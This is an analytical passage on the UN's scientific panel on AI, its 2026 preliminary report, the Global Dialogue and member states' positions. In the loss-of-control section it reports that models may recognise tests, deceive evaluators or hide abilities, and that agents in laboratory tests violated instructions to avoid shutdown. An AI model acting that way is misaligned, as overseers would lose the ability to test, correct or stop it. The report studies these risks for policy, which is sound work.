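The General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

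According to the UN's official summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty and competition. She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The panel can only summarise research, so her objection makes more sense as a warning about what might follow. The summary contains no American argument about how dangerous AI is.

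China supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions, as a "core issue". At the dialogue in July, Song Haitao, one of the two Chinese members, said that countries in the global South lacked the means to assess AI, audit its safety and set standards, and that China was helping through the UN, according to 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Xinhua report in Chinese. He also recommended open-source AI to these countries. That advice may well be right, and it also suits China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models.

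The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had similar priorities. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq's delegate said on the group's behalf that AI's benefits depended on a fair framework that gave everyone access and took account of sovereignty. He said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that this did not mean it had given up on capacity-building. Uruguay, speaking for the group in February 2026, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote.

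The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence and letting companies, academics and campaigners take part in the dialogue. Its delegate in 2025 also welcomed the agreement without a vote as a sign that the UN was still relevant. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained, saying the Russian nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

None of the delegates quoted in the UN's summaries of the two meetings mentioned catastrophic risk, loss of control or extinction. Most of these governments saw the panel as a remedy for being left out of decisions about AI. They may also have wanted warnings about extreme danger, but did not give that as their reason.

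### Catastrophic misuse in the panel's first report

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its *Preliminary Report*, the first UN assessment of AI by a standing scientific body, in about three months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was blunter than the advisory body had been, writing that the gap between rapidly improving abilities and effective ways to manage risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave misuse by novices and weak control over autonomous systems as examples.

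They warned that advanced AI may let inexperienced people cause harm through fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. The list groups ordinary fraud with engineered disease, a weakness it shares with the advisory body's survey question about malicious use.

The evidence is most detailed on cyberattacks. The panel reported that preview models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks of testing. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Another, 16 years old, was in a section of widely used video software that automated tests had run five million times. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox with the help of such models in April 2026, compared with 20 to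 30 in a typical month of 2025.

CyberGym measures the same ability more systematically, by having an AI agent reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The best systems in 2026 succeeded in 83.1 per cent of them, up from 22.6 per cent a year earlier. Mozilla's engineers used this ability to repair their browser. Because a criminal could also use it, for example to break into a power company, developers gave the strongest models only to selected organisations. The panel pointed out that this left a decision affecting international security to companies.

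Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's and Mozilla's own publications, which the panel cited. The panel wrote that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent testing, confidence in safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. The advisory body's design left this gap in access open.

The panel was much less certain about biological weapons. Its members wrote that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for making and using bioengineered agents. But they put this in their chapter on evidence gaps, because the extent of the danger and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood". They also noted that their mandate excludes chemical and biological misuse that concerns the military, so the panel can study a terrorist group that uses AI to alter a virus but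 not an army that does so.

The panel addressed a gap that the advisory body had left on open models. A table in its report rates developers' ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for models that a company keeps to itself and "almost none" for models with published weights. The panel still described open-source AI as a pillar of modern technology, with examples from crop forecasting and medical imaging, but it called for rigorous safety tests before publication.

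### Loss of control in the panel's first report

The panel's argument about loss of control starts with agents, which can browse the web, run code and manage other agents with little supervision. The more freedom people give agents, the greater the chance of losing control of one. Tests may not reveal which agents are dangerous, because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. A model that can also deceive could behave well in the test and differently afterwards, or hide an ability that would alarm the testers, so the results would give people false reassurance.

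The members then considered AI that helps to build AI, citing a report that developers already use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel treated these older results as a minimum. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The panel wrote that this would make loss of control more likely, because people would struggle to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans".

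AI policies often call for human oversight, but the panel found that nobody has turned it into a requirement that an inspector could measure, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene and whether they can reverse what the agent has done. Adding a reviewer at the end of every task does not necessarily help. The panel recommended that people focus on work that involves high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or whose results a machine cannot check.

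These findings are serious but unevenly supported. The main paragraph on loss of control cites no research, although the report has hundreds of references. In the summary, the members wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the detailed findings they wrote, more mildly, that such methods "remain underdeveloped". They gave no probability or date, and did not use the words "extinction" or "existential" in their findings.

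The panel's best-known sentence, that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions, is weaker than it sounds, because there is no such guarantee about human employees either. The evidence that agents already violate instructions, in some cases to avoid being shut down, is more informative, although the shutdown cases the panel described in its summary came from laboratory tests.

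In 2024 the American government doubted that a scientific panel could agree on what counts as evidence about AI's future. The panel reached agreement partly by stating what is still unknown. Its disclaimer describes "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point, so some of the 40 members may have had reservations about the statements on what is unknown.

The members mostly kept within their non-prescriptive mandate, but a government could reasonably read what they wrote about agentic AI as advice. They called it "a step change that demands action" and wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an agent, to ensure that society does not build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

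When the panel gave examples in July of subjects for thematic briefs, it listed topics ranging from child safety and the environment to space and financial markets, but not loss of control. It published a brief on loss of control on 21 September, the month after OpenAI and METR released their accounts of the Hugging Face attack. The advisory body's idea of ad hoc reports on new risks therefore worked in its first serious test, at least as a way to inform governments quickly.

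### The International AI Safety Report

The UN panel had a separate assessment to draw on, the *International AI Safety Report*, a series requested by the countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Bengio and more than 90 co-authors published the second full edition in February 2026, the month the UN panel was appointed. It covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. For this edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed.

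Besides Bengio, at least one member of the UN panel, Balaraman Ravindran of India, helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Yi Zeng, a former member of the advisory body. The UN panel cited the report several times, including on problems in making AI follow human intentions and on the "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may have lost their chance by the time the evidence is clear.

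Because the two reports share material, they are weaker as independent confirmation of each other. If the UN panel repeats a conclusion from the Bletchley series, the repetition shows that a wider group of scientists accepts it, but not that a second team reached it independently. The wider group's acceptance is still valuable because the UN panel's authority comes from the General Assembly. A government that ignored a British summit's project would find it harder to dismiss a report by scientists it had voted to appoint.

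The *International AI Safety Report* can go deeper into technical dangers because it does not also have to cover farming, schools, wages and minority languages. But the UN panel has a guaranteed audience, since it presents its findings to the dialogue every year. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, five days after the panel released its findings. Preparations had begun in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in these submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

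That result is some evidence against the idea that safety is the concern of powerful states and development the concern of everyone else. Most governments have no leading AI company to supervise, so it makes sense for them to ask for skills and computers. Companies, academics and campaigners chose safety for different reasons, and the word covers child protection and data security as well as loss of control, so the ranking doesn't measure how many people feared a catastrophe.

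The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. During the meeting, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia spoke of more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. Both country counts are lower than the 193 member states that Brookings reported, all of which had the right to attend. Three minutes of speaking time for each of the 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours of a two-day programme that also included companies, scientists and campaigners.

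Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities, followed by human rights, capacity and transparency. But when he and the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, gave examples, they spoke mostly about children and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images that often target women. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Tammsaar said that the risks were "very real" but that governments should not stop innovation.

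CADE identified unequal access, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation as the summary's recurring themes. Loss of control was not among them, although the panel had just presented its warnings to the same meeting. Participants did discuss human oversight, and Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported calls to move from abstract ethics to practical measures. The resolution did not ask for an agreement on dangerous models, and two days of talks could hardly have produced one.

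Governments have a better opportunity at the second session, in New York in May 2027, because it is the only point in the process where they must try to agree on a shared text about priorities. The session's co-chairs have to hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the compact.

### The other five recommendations

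| Recommendation, 2024 | What had become of it by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI office | No new office in the resolution; existing UN staff support the panel and dialogue |
| Global fund | A proposal before the General Assembly, with no public figure for its size in July |
| Capacity development network | Work left to existing UN agencies and programmes |
| Standards exchange | Work left to existing standards bodies; compatibility of national rules is a topic for the dialogue |
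| Data framework | Open data is a topic for the dialogue |

The resolution asked Guterres to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources", using staff from across the UN, and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to donate. Amandeep Singh Gill, whose office had served the advisory body, is now his Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Existing staff can therefore do some of what the advisory body wanted from an AI office. But the advisory body also wanted the office to help governments state their risk thresholds early on, which matters for extreme risk. In July 2026 the panel reported that thresholds were still "defined by the developers, without standardized evaluation or external verification".

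The fund has moved slowly. Baerbock said in July that governments would take it up in the Assembly's next session, which began in September, as part of a wider reform of the UN. She thought it was too early to discuss figures. The delay matters little for catastrophic risk, since the fund would mostly have paid for modest models and training, but it matters more to the governments that put capacity-building first.

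Disagreement holds back standards more than a lack of organisations does. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, as saying in July, "It's much more difficult to reach consensus." The panel found no comparable standards for evaluating AI across countries, which is the problem the standards exchange was meant to solve.

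These five recommendations all needed money, staff or authority over other people's work. Governments accepted the other two, which mainly needed volunteer experts and delegates willing to meet.

### What came from the advisory body

On a page by Minkara, the UN's Washington information centre calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. That is mostly fair, but the final report came out too late to have had much effect on the decision to create the panel. The idea is also older than the advisory body. Guterres named the IPCC as a possible model in July 2023, before he appointed any members.

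The final report probably had more influence on the details. Negotiators spent the next eleven months designing the panel and settled on a size in the middle of the suggested range, independent members who serve in a personal capacity, and an open call for candidates. These features are common in UN expert groups, so the resemblance suggests the report's influence but doesn't prove it.

The report's smaller influences on the panel are easier to identify. The panel cited *Governing AI for Humanity* for the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. It also said that 118 countries are outside the main discussions on AI governance, a figure it took from the UN's trade and development agency and which matches the advisory body's count. Its members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", the same odd phrase the advisory body had used, so someone evidently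 copied the disclaimer without correcting it.

The advisory body helped to create the panel that delivered warnings about loss of control to every government, but other researchers supplied the substance of those warnings. The advisory body's final report contained little for the panel to build on, and most of the evidence about deceptive models, autonomous agents and cyberattacks appeared after 2024.

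Several other initiatives of 2025 and 2026 did not result from the advisory body's work, though they may appear to. Non-profit groups organised the call for red lines, and Finland and Norway led the September appeal for control of frontier models. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in Geneva after the dialogue, has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and ZTE. It is modelled on an earlier commission on broadband and aims to widen access and build trust.

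### Extreme risk at the UN in September 2026

The language of UN officials had changed a good deal since Guterres launched the advisory body "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the human rights chief, warned that AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". His warning is notable because human rights officials have usually leaned toward putting present harms first. However, he does not speak for member states, and he offered no new technical evidence of his own.

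Bengio had been more precise when the panel released its first findings. He said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could accept this, because it is a claim about missing knowledge.

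On 23 September the Security Council held a briefing on AI and international security. The Council can discuss military AI, which the panel and the dialogue have to avoid. It can also make decisions that bind states, though any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In Geneva, someone asked Baerbock on stage how the UN could give the global South real power over AI's rules. She said that finding agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". The panel's next annual report will go to the governments that meet in New York in May 2027, and they will decide whether control of advanced AI is one of their priorities.
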